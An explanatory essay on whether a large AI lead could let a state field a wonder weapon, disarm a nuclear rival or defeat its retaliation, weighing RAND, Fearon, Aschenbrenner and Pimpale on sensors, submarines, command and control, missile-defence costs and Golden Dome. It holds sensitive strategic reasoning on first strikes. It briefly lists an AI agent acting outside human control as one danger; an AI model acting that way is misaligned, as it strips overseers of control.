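# Wonder weapons, disabling cyberattacks and influence operations: what a state could do with a large AI lead

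## What are a unilateral AI advantage and a wonder weapon?

A state whose artificial intelligence was far better than anyone else's might be able to build weapons, cripple computers or sway foreign populations in ways that its rivals could not counter. In March 2025 a vice president of RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence and public policy, described a concrete version of this possibility to the US Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones.

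Mitre posed this as a hypothetical, and it is striking largely because the change would be so sudden. Countries have trained large numbers of programmers before, but over decades and where their rivals could see it happening. Programmers find flaws in software as well as fix them, so a million new ones in a single country could upset the *offence-defence balance* in cyberspace, which is whether a given effort achieves more when a state puts it into attack or into defence. In the testimony, Mitre leaves open which side would benefit.

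A *unilateral AI advantage* is a period in which one state's AI is so much more capable than its rivals' that the state can do things they can neither match nor counter. A state with better AI does not have this advantage if its rivals can copy the system within weeks or blunt its effects with ordinary precautions.

Most writers on the subject have in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but they define it differently. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a RAND research initiative, describes human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all such tasks. In a sceptical chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial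 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, and regards "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as more a placeholder than a definition. These differences matter when the authors seem to contradict one another, because we can infer little about what a human-level system would do for its owner from a weapon that only a superintelligence could design.

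### Sudden weapons and slow shifts

Mitre's testimony drew on a paper he published with his colleague Joel Predd in February 2025, which sorts the dangers of AGI into five national security problems. AGI might produce a wonder weapon. It might shift the global balance of power by changing how states use their existing strengths. It might act as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor", guiding non-experts through making weapons of mass destruction. It might act as an agent outside human control. And the race to obtain it might cause the conflict that the competitors hoped to deter.

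That last danger can arise even if the technology does not work. Mitre warned that beliefs about what AGI can do could become as important as the technology itself. A state that expects to be weaker later may launch a *preventive attack*, while one that believes an attack is imminent may launch a *pre-emptive* one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

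A *wonder weapon* is a new capability that would by itself give its owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a tool so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to retaliate by cyberattack. Whoever obtains such a weapon first has what strategists call a *first-mover advantage*, which comes from having a capability before others rather than from using it better. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by the US defence programme SMA of a talk Mitre gave in June 2025, adds a second candidate, a tool that accurately predicts the outcomes of complex scenarios. According to the summary, no such tools existed at that date.

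In a systemic shift, Mitre argues, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. AGI might change whether militaries do better by hiding or searching, by buying a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and by commanding from the centre or delegating. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a much earlier example of the same pattern. Inventors developed the marine chronometer, which nobody would have called a weapon, for commercial navigation. It let ships fix their longitude precisely, so European navies could reach countries that had been safe from them.

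Wonder weapons and systemic shifts overlap more than the list suggests. A million programmers are a general-purpose workforce, which looks like a systemic shift, but they might put together a cyber strike in a month, and that strike would be a wonder weapon. The SMA summary even attributes decisive advantage to the first successful adopter of AGI rather than to the owner of a particular device. Timing is probably a better way to tell the two apart. Rivals can respond to a systemic shift as it happens, whereas the owner of a wonder weapon acts before they have a response.

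Any claim of decisive advantage over a major power must also account for nuclear deterrence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that when two states each have a *second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces that can survive the other's first blow, both will hold back from a large-scale attack because devastating retaliation is nearly certain. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, stresses that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. He says this is why North Korea, with 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy, can deter invasion by much larger powers. On his account, an attacker could overcome this deterrence either with a *splendid first strike* or with a defence that stops practically every warhead, however it is delivered. A splendid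 first strike destroys or disables all of the opponent's means of retaliation, whether by hitting the weapons or by paralysing *nuclear command and control*, the people, sensors and communications through which a government orders their use.

### What other writers expected

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. For a state, this means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chooses to. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on what everyone else has, so one that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination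 may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction. North Korea, for example, can threaten terrible destruction but doesn't dominate any other country.

By 2025, the expectation that powerful AI would yield such an advantage was common enough that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treated it as a doctrine, with examples from RAND and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

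He expects swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, "impenetrable missile defense" and superhuman hacking that could cripple much of an adversary's military. He also thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons.

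The Gulf War is an odd example of this. The coalition won with a combination of guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and better tank sights, which its forces had spent years buying and learning to use. In Mitre's terms, that is a systemic shift. To argue from the war that a lead of a year or two would be decisive, Aschenbrenner also has to assume that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and that robot factories would then mass-produce the results. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or what frictions might slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances.

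Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of an AI data company, distinguish between two kinds of "superweapons", which Aschenbrenner does not. Some would give a state "subnuclear dominance", allowing it to subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. Examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Others would give a "strategic monopoly" and leave rivals at the owner's mercy: sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines, a way of locating every mobile launcher, or an anti-missile system that removes an adversary's ability to strike back. They also list a "fog of war machine" that hides a state's intentions behind elaborate deceptions, and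 "unknown unknowns". The possibility of unknown unknowns is a fair reason for caution, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because no evidence can count against it.

Neither catalogue gives much weight to *influence operations*, which are organised attempts by a state to change what people in another state believe or do, usually while hiding its own role. Fearon, who is sceptical about the weapons, worries more about subversion.

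### The rocket behind the phrase

"Wonder weapon" translates *Wunderwaffe*, a word from German propaganda of the Second World War. The best-known example is the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile used in war. From September 1944 Germany fired about 3,000 of them, mostly at London and Antwerp. The army's rocket programme cost about two billion Reichsmarks, an enormous sum for a country short of fuel, aircraft and labour. No defence could stop a V-2 in flight, but each one carried only about a tonne of explosive and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Together they delivered roughly as much explosive as Allied bombers could drop in one or two of their heaviest raids. The rockets killed thousands of civilians but did not change the course of the war.

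So an advanced weapon that the enemy cannot intercept may still not be a wonder weapon. But the same war also produced the atomic bomb, and in 1944 an outsider would have struggled to say which of the two programmes would produce a wonder weapon. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, observes that expectations about new weapons affect how states behave whether or not the weapons perform as expected, and that forecasters rely too heavily on the most extreme past cases. People arguing about AI nearly always use the atomic bomb as their extreme case.

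### Five conditions

To work as a wonder weapon, a capability has to meet five conditions. Somebody must be able to invent it, and the state must be able to build and field it in time, trust it without a full test, use it before the rival adapts, and turn the result into something it wants politically. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success and the steps were independent, the chance of all five succeeding would be about one in three. The steps are not independent, however, because AI strong enough to invent the weapon might well help to build it too.

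**A wonder weapon can be made up to suit the argument.** Fearon complains that the debate often resembles Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If one side supposes that AGI could hack a rival's nuclear command and control, the other can reply that the rival would disconnect it from outside networks. The first side can then suppose that AGI could brainwash or extort the officers who run it. Fearon is not sure what could be done in that case, and doubts that nuclear weapons would even be among the five worst problems. No policy can protect against an AGI that is allowed every capability consistent with physics, so he looks for bounds on what it could do, though he concedes that they cannot be tight. Prediction has limits, for example. If a general chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no machine can anticipate the choice, at least until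 the order goes out. Nor could AGI say for certain whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. These limits count heavily against the perfect prediction tool in the SMA summary. A weaker tool is more plausible, since Pruet and colleagues report that AI systems already forecast world events about as accurately as experts do. Such a tool is useful to a government, but a rival can buy it too.

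**It can be built and fielded in time.** The time available is the length of the state's lead. Fearon points out that a state with an idea for a superb drone swarm still needs factories and production processes, each requiring many small decisions, and that an armed force must make more decisions to bring the swarm into service. People and organisations with conflicting preferences make these decisions, and a better design does not remove the conflict. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. This objection is much weaker for software. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough on their own, before anyone deployed them widely, if their hacking could shut down an opponent's forces.

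**Its owner can trust it without a full test.** The Manhattan Project could test a bomb in the desert before using one on a city, but nobody can rehearse disarming a nuclear power. Fearon compares this with a national air traffic system, which is also enormously complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from its faults. A disarming strike happens once, and thousands of uncertain steps have to go right. AGI could improve simulations of a strike, but they would still rest on assumptions about things the attacker has never observed, and it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better than the old ones or badly misleading. A reckless leader might attack anyway, so this condition limits what a careful government would risk more than what is physically possible.

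**It can be used before the rival adapts.** States that fear a new weapon look for ways round it, and Fearon thinks they have many options even without AGI of their own. Whether those options are enough often depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what one side must spend to neutralise each unit of money the other side spends. If a defender needs three dollars of interceptors to stop one dollar of missiles and decoys, an attacker with a third of the budget can keep up. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. That might work against a rival who keeps building the same missile, but not against one who smuggles the warhead in by another route, which is the sort of reply Fearon expects.

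**It can be turned into a political result.** The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a far larger economy. Fearon observes that these advantages have given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Much better AI would make a state far stronger in the first kind of contest, but the state could still lose a nuclear crisis to a weaker opponent that cared more about the outcome, unless its AI had first removed that opponent's ability to threaten nuclear war.

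## Could AI let a state disarm a nuclear rival or block its retaliation?

An attacker would probably combine the two ways around nuclear deterrence, a disarming first strike and missile defence, because a defence that could not stop a thousand warheads might stop the dozen that the first strike missed.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a rival or block its retaliation if the rival has put effort into its nuclear forces. The most detailed argument on the other side is *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. He imagines the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leader uses its AI to design satellites, underwater drones and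 interceptors for a fraction of what they cost now. His argument does not rely on superintelligence, only on AI that can do most programming and nearly all routine office work.

His shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, appeared in the newsletter AI Frontiers in June 2026. It says the attacker must sink the missile submarines, destroy the mobile launchers and hit every silo at the same time, before the rival can react to its own radar and satellite warnings, and then intercept whatever survives. A country on alert is much harder to disarm, so Pimpale thinks the attacker's best chance is a surprise attack in peacetime, when bombers are on their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea.

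### Why destroying most of the weapons is not enough

A single nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and weapons specialists. An attacker that cares about its own cities therefore needs almost total success, and the chance of total success falls quickly as the number of targets grows.

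Suppose the rival has hidden its launchers, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of launchers, which is about 60 per cent for 10 launchers and 0.6 per cent for 100. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent on each. Even 99 per cent, which would be remarkable for any targeting system, gives only a 37 per cent chance.

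This sum assumes that the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is independent of the others. But launchers share a design, a few patrol areas and a communications network, so a radar technique that finds one under camouflage will probably find the others too. If a breakthrough raised the attacker's success rate from 95 to 99.9 per cent against every launcher at once, its chance of destroying all 100 would rise from 0.6 to 90 per cent. In the extreme case, a sensor exposes either every launcher or none. If such a sensor works 95 per cent of the time, and the attacker can destroy whatever it exposes, the chance of destroying them all is 95 per cent whether the rival has 10 launchers or 1,000.

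A fault shared by all of an attacker's estimates can make its chance of success lower than it believes. An attacker might put its chance of destroying each launcher at 0.999 and its chance of destroying them all at 90 per cent. But those estimates may all depend on the same image-recognition software. If there is a one-in-three chance that the rival has built a decoy that fools the software, the true chance of destroying every launcher is at most about 60 per cent.

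A software failure would also be much worse than independent misses. If each of 100 missiles had an independent 5 per cent chance of being missed, the attacker should expect about five to survive, and more than ten would survive only about 1 per cent of the time. If a decoy defeated the software, nearly all 100 would survive, and a missile defence built to stop five would be of little use.

### Finding the submarines

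Submarines on patrol are the hardest targets, although navies have found them before. In the Cold War, the US Navy picked up Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed and sent its own submarines to trail them. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who said his staff could count the Soviet missile submarines and knew exactly where each one was. Submarines have since become quieter. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could find even China's relatively noisy submarines once a crisis began.

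An attacker would need several kinds of sensor to find submarines, because each fails in different conditions. *Synthetic aperture radar*, which builds a detailed image from echoes collected along a satellite's path, works at night and through cloud. It can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, but the wake fades if the submarine goes deeper or slows down. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, can reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or ice. Magnetic detectors have a short range, because a submarine's magnetic signal drops to an eighth of its strength each time the distance doubles.

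AI might help most with *sensor fusion*, combining readings from different instruments into one picture. Signals too faint to be useful alone might together locate a submarine. Pimpale also notes that much of this work is software, which engineers can improve quickly. Better autonomy would let underwater drones follow a submarine once another sensor had found it. Small drones currently struggle to do this for long because diesel engines are noisy and a small hull puts the sensors close to the engine.

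The attacker also has to strike before the information goes stale. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine up to 3.6 kilometres away. A submarine moving at a slow five knots covers about 4.6 kilometres in half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Even if the attacker knew its exact position at launch, it could be out of range by the time a warhead arrived. In ten minutes it covers only 1.5 kilometres, so the attacker needs either weapons close by or several warheads for each submarine. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that using several would be especially awkward for China, which has only about 600 warheads for all its targets.

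A navy that suspects one of its submarines is being followed can lead the pursuer past friendly warships and listening stations, a manoeuvre the Soviet navy called "delousing". It can also build decoys and patrol under the ice. Fearon reports Andrew Lim's suggestion that governments worried about submarines becoming easy to detect at sea could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

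Specialists disagree about whether new technology favours submarines or the forces hunting them. Pimpale reports that the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones help the hunters, while a 2025 study by Stefanick concluded that submarines have more to gain over the next 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about two navies that modernise together, but he argues that a state with a large AI lead could improve its search network faster than a rival could replace its submarines. He thinks a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design work, whereas a country could put new satellites into orbit in a year or two. The leading state might complete the whole network in two to four years, while its rival still relied on submarines designed to evade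 an earlier generation of sensors. This is a reasonable argument that the rival would be temporarily vulnerable, but it depends on the rival having no quicker response than building a new submarine, and new patrol routes and decoys take much less time.

### Mobile launchers and silos

Mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry intercontinental missiles, are much easier to find than submarines. Russia and China have them and the United States does not, so China would not have to find any in an attack on the United States. Radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, and a launcher can drive between shelters in the gaps. Continuous coverage would remove these gaps, and Pimpale thinks either the United States or China could have it by about 2030. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028. AI would help to distinguish missile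 launchers from ordinary trucks in the large volume of images, though Pimpale concedes that the basic capability hardly needs AI.

The defender's countermeasures hardly need AI either. A tunnel of metal mesh over a road blocks radar, just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps microwaves in. A layer of cloth on top defeats cameras, and dummy launchers make the attacker spread its warheads over more targets. Pimpale estimates that a government could do all this within months. The attacker could then use satellites with lasers tuned to detect exhaust gas seeping through the mesh, and the defender could respond by sealing the tunnels or running the trucks on electricity. He argues that the defender would eventually have swapped a cheap force that can hide anywhere for an expensive network of fixed shelters, similar to those the United States considered and dropped for its MX missile in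 the 1980s. He admits that many launchers would probably still survive inside those shelters. An attacker who wants to exploit the launchers' vulnerability to detection has to develop its sensors in secret and strike before the mesh goes up.

Silos cannot move, so an attacker knows where they are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. In 2006 Lieber and Press analysed a hypothetical surprise American attack on Russian forces on low alert. According to Pimpale, they counted 799 aim points, including silos, garrisons and airfields, and calculated that the attack would take 2,890 warheads. He adds that they made several optimistic assumptions and that Russia's defences were then in poor repair.

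Greater accuracy would let an attacker use fewer and smaller warheads. The usual measure of accuracy is the *circular error probable*, the radius within which half of the warheads land. Because the reach of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, halving the miss distance cuts the yield needed to about an eighth. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press's 2017 paper, says that a missile with an error of 50 metres could destroy a hardened silo with 5 kilotons, and that 0.3 kilotons would be enough with an error of 10 to 15 metres. Some shorter-range missiles had already achieved an error of 50 metres, but no intercontinental missile had.

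Smaller warheads would also weaken one moral barrier to an attack, the number of people it would kill. A 1986 study of strikes on American silos with half-megaton warheads estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from blast and 2.2 to 14.9 million from fallout. Pimpale thinks tiny, precise warheads could reduce the total to tens of thousands. That looks optimistic for a complete attack, because the attacker would also have to hit bomber bases, which are generally closer to cities. The 1986 study estimated that strikes on those bases alone would immediately kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people, though it assumed much larger warheads than Pimpale does.

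### Launch on warning and command and control

A government can fire its missiles after detecting incoming warheads but before they land, a practice called *launch on warning*. Satellites or radar must detect the attack, and the warning must reach the leaders, who must decide what to do and send an authenticated order. Crews must then launch the missiles from their silos. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and either Russia or China. A missile fired on a flattened path from a submarine near the coast could take ten minutes. Pimpale notes that Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to absorb the warning and respond.

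An attacker could do much of this with existing weapons, and Pimpale calls it the part of the plan that depends least on AI. Some governments might not launch on warning anyway. In 1997 a White House official said that American policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating, because early-warning systems can be wrong. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was a minute from telephoning President Carter when another call told him it was a false alarm. A state can respond to a faster attack by deciding more quickly, but it is then less likely to catch such a mistake.

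AI might be more effective against the computers and communications that carry warnings and orders. Much of their software is old and probably has flaws, and AI is getting good at finding flaws. Pimpale's AI Frontiers article cites the AI company Anthropic's model Mythos as evidence of that skill. But he thinks it unlikely that anyone could take over a warning system outright, and expects an attacker to try to confuse operators, delay them or make them doubt their screens.

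Many of these systems have no connection to outside networks. This *air gap* helps protect them, although malicious software can cross one, as the computer worm Stuxnet did. The gap also makes it hard for an attacker to explore the system beforehand, and a defender who notices a probe can repair the flaw it exposed. Fearon suggests that governments could protect their radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes held by sender and receiver. He also observes that disabling communications has only a temporary effect. To disarm the rival for good, the attacker must still destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

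Submarines are the easiest to cut off, because seawater absorbs most radio waves. The US Navy sends their launch orders on very low frequencies, from large land stations and from aircraft that trail a long antenna. An enemy could easily destroy the land stations. The aircraft transmit at about 200 kilowatts, against 1.8 megawatts for a land station, so Pimpale thinks an attacker with its own transmitters could jam their signals. He thinks silos would be harder to isolate, since a government can bury spare cables more cheaply than an enemy can bomb them.

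A submarine that has lost contact with its government can still fire its missiles. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister saying what to do if the government has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, lets officers in a bunker order retaliation if they cannot reach the leadership. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by about ten minutes, though he stresses that the figure is rough. It would also kill the people with the authority to surrender. A delay helps an attacker only if it can find and destroy the remaining weapons in that time, so even after a highly effective cyberattack it would still have to find the submarines.

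### What it costs to stop a missile

An attacker that fails to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons needs a defence against the rest. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of destroying its target. If each interceptor's chance of missing is independent of the others, a warhead targeted by six interceptors has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through. At six per warhead, the 44 interceptors could defend against seven warheads. A single missile submarine may carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each.

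The defender can build more interceptors, but its rival can respond by building more missiles. Who wins this race depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, which Pimpale illustrates with round numbers in his AI Frontiers article. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends, and loses the race. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender spends 10 cents for every $1 its rival spends and can keep building until it is safe.

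In this example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. But Pimpale also forecasts in the same article that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. With a 55 per cent success rate, the defender would want about six for each warhead, and a missile may carry eight warheads. Forty-eight interceptors at $100,000 each cost $4.8 million, so the defender would again spend more than its rival, almost five times as much, without counting decoys.

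Decoys are a serious problem for defences that try to intercept warheads after the missile has released them. In the vacuum of space, light objects travel on the same path as heavy ones, so an interceptor may not be able to tell a warhead from a balloon. The alternative is to hit the missile in its *boost phase*, the three to five minutes when the rocket is still burning and has released nothing. One interceptor can then destroy all the warheads and decoys, but it has to be close enough to reach the rocket in time. For launches deep inside Russia or China, that means keeping interceptors in orbit.

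Interceptors in orbit are constantly moving around the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from an enemy's missile fields to stop a launch. The American Physical Society group calculated how many a country would need to always have enough within reach of a launch from North Korea. It based the calculation on two missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18.

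| Missiles launched together | Time allowed to decide whether to fire | Interceptors needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | None | 400 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | None | 1,600 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 30 seconds | About 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 30 seconds | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | None | About 1,600 |

These numbers appear in arguments about AI with little explanation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, for example, says that stopping a single Hwasong-18 would require more than 1,600 interceptors. That matches the physicists' estimate that a system able to stop one Hwasong-18 would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, roughly four times as much as the 400-interceptor system for one Hwasong-15. The physicists' report also gives 1,600 as the number of interceptors needed for four Hwasong-15s, so the figure is easy to attach to the wrong missile.

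The method comes from a 2003 American Physical Society study. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) summarised the study's conclusion that destroying missiles before they release their warheads would be very difficult at best and sometimes impractical. The calculation requires at least one interceptor to be within range of every missile at all times. It assumes that interceptors never fail and the enemy uses no countermeasures, so real requirements would be higher.

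AI could eliminate the 30 seconds of decision time, which would cut the number of interceptors needed against four missiles by about a quarter. But the state would have to let software fire within moments of a rocket launch, before anyone had checked whether the launch was an attack.

The American Physical Society group puts the initial cost at $8 billion to $13 billion for the 400 interceptors and $100 billion to $180 billion for the 5,500. An additional missile costs the attacker about $20 million, and the group concludes that the defence would have to spend 1,000 times as much to match it. That figure is rounded, and the group's own totals give a ratio of between 400 and 900 to one.

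They also use 2012 prices, and building and launching satellites has become much cheaper since then. The same report puts SpaceX's Starlink satellites at about $3 million per tonne, including launch. At that price, the 240 tonnes needed to stop one Hwasong-15 would cost $720 million, still 36 times the missile's price. To match the missile's price, the whole system, including the rockets, sensors and launches, would have to cost about $83 per kilogram.

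Pimpale proposes 100,000 space-based interceptors for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. If they weighed as much as the physicists assume, they would total 60,000 tonnes and cost $180 billion at Starlink's cost per tonne. His estimate therefore requires either much lighter interceptors or a much lower cost per tonne. He names mass production as his main technical uncertainty, because factories depend on unwritten practical knowledge that an AI cannot easily learn.

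Pimpale's case is stronger when the defence only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles on the ground, the rival must build 20 missiles, at a cost of $400 million, to get one more into the air. Stopping a Hwasong-15 would cost $720 million, which is less than twice what the rival spends. Stopping the solid-fuelled missile would cost about seven times what the rival spends, and the attacker must also pay for the warheads that destroy the other 19. The exchange still favours the rival, but a big fall in costs could erase that advantage. By the physicists' estimates, 100,000 interceptors could handle roughly 60 solid-fuelled missiles launched together from one area. That could be enough after a very successful first strike, but Pimpale does not claim that his system would stop an intact arsenal.

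But the rival can see such a system being built. It could shoot down interceptors while only a few were in orbit, or build more missiles during the three to five years that Pimpale allows for construction.

### Golden Dome in October 2026

The United States is already trying to build part of this. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind, including those by major powers. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first aim on 17 September 2026, which is to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A first stage, due in 2028, links existing defences. A second, due in 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

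Nobody outside the Pentagon can say with confidence what this will cost. Guetlein estimates $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully carries out the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says the budget office is costing a different design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the office's analysts on the real one. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports that about 70 per cent of the $1.2 trillion would go on space-based interceptors. The budget office said that even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

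The interceptors are at an early stage. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as more or less the Brilliant Pebbles scheme of 35 years ago, in which each satellite would carry its own sensors and so need no separate network to direct it. In August, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed a first set of ground tests, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The companies are due to attempt an interception in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme*.

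Golden Dome may run out of money first. The president asked for $18 billion for it in the 2027 budget year through a special spending bill, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, now thinks this money is unlikely to arrive. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that Guetlein had already warned that the effort would probably end without the extra funding.

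### Which objections survive a very large lead?

Much of the case against a disarming strike rests on cost and speed, and a large enough lead in AI would weaken those arguments. If one side can build sensors and interceptors ten times faster than the other can build missiles, today's prices are a poor guide to the outcome. But some objections do not depend on how far ahead one side is.

The strike still needs a full-scale test, which nobody can run. Fearon adds that automation does not solve this, because it replaces fallible people with more hardware and software, which can also fail. An attacker could test some parts of the plan. It could practise following a rival's real submarines every day for a year and record how often it succeeded, as the US Navy in effect did in the 1980s, and it could test interceptors against its own missiles. But it could not rehearse hitting everything within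 the same few minutes, or learn what the rival's officers would do in that time. A large lead might therefore give an attacker good reasons to trust each component without showing whether the whole strike would work.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon summarises him, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer, however advanced, could solve the sensor-fusion problems in a disarming strike. Such problems grow quickly. If three satellites each record the same ten trucks, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the sightings, and every decoy multiplies that number.

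However, results of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only a good approximation in an ordinary case. People and computers routinely find workable answers to theoretically intractable problems, such as those in scheduling. Geist's argument is more convincing when a country uses decoys and random movements to make the problem harder than when it leaves its launchers parked in their garrisons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also expect nuclear deterrence to outlast advances in AI.

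A rival that no longer trusts its missiles can deliver a bomb another way. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities, given how many drugs get through. He notes that Ukraine hid attack drones deep inside Russia before using them against airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a coast underwater, seemingly in part because of American work on missile defence.

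Pimpale rates Poseidon as the least credible threat to a successful attacker, since nobody has confirmed that it works and it can reach only coastal targets. On smuggling, he points out that the risk of discovery rises with every bomb. This is a much smaller problem for a defender who needs to threaten only two or three cities than for an attacker trying to destroy hundreds of silos. Smuggling would still be very risky for the defender, because a bomb discovered in peacetime could start a war, but an attacker could never be sure that it had found every bomb. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions still worse options for a desperate state, including engineered pathogens and a huge radioactive bomb that the state could set off at home.

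How much a large lead achieves therefore depends on the target. The same essay concludes that the United States could probably not disarm China, because China has AI of its own and could use any period of American doubt to improve its forces. Russia has a large and varied arsenal, but the essay rates it as more exposed in the long run because it has almost no AI industry to modernise that arsenal. The essay rates smaller nuclear powers as much more vulnerable to a disarming strike, because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

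North Korea is the obvious example. If an attacker faced only ten hidden launchers and could destroy each with a probability of 0.99, it would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a modest missile defence might stop an attack from a single surviving launcher. The attacker would still risk losing a city. Fearon also points out that Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to bombard it with conventional missiles, even after losing all its nuclear weapons.

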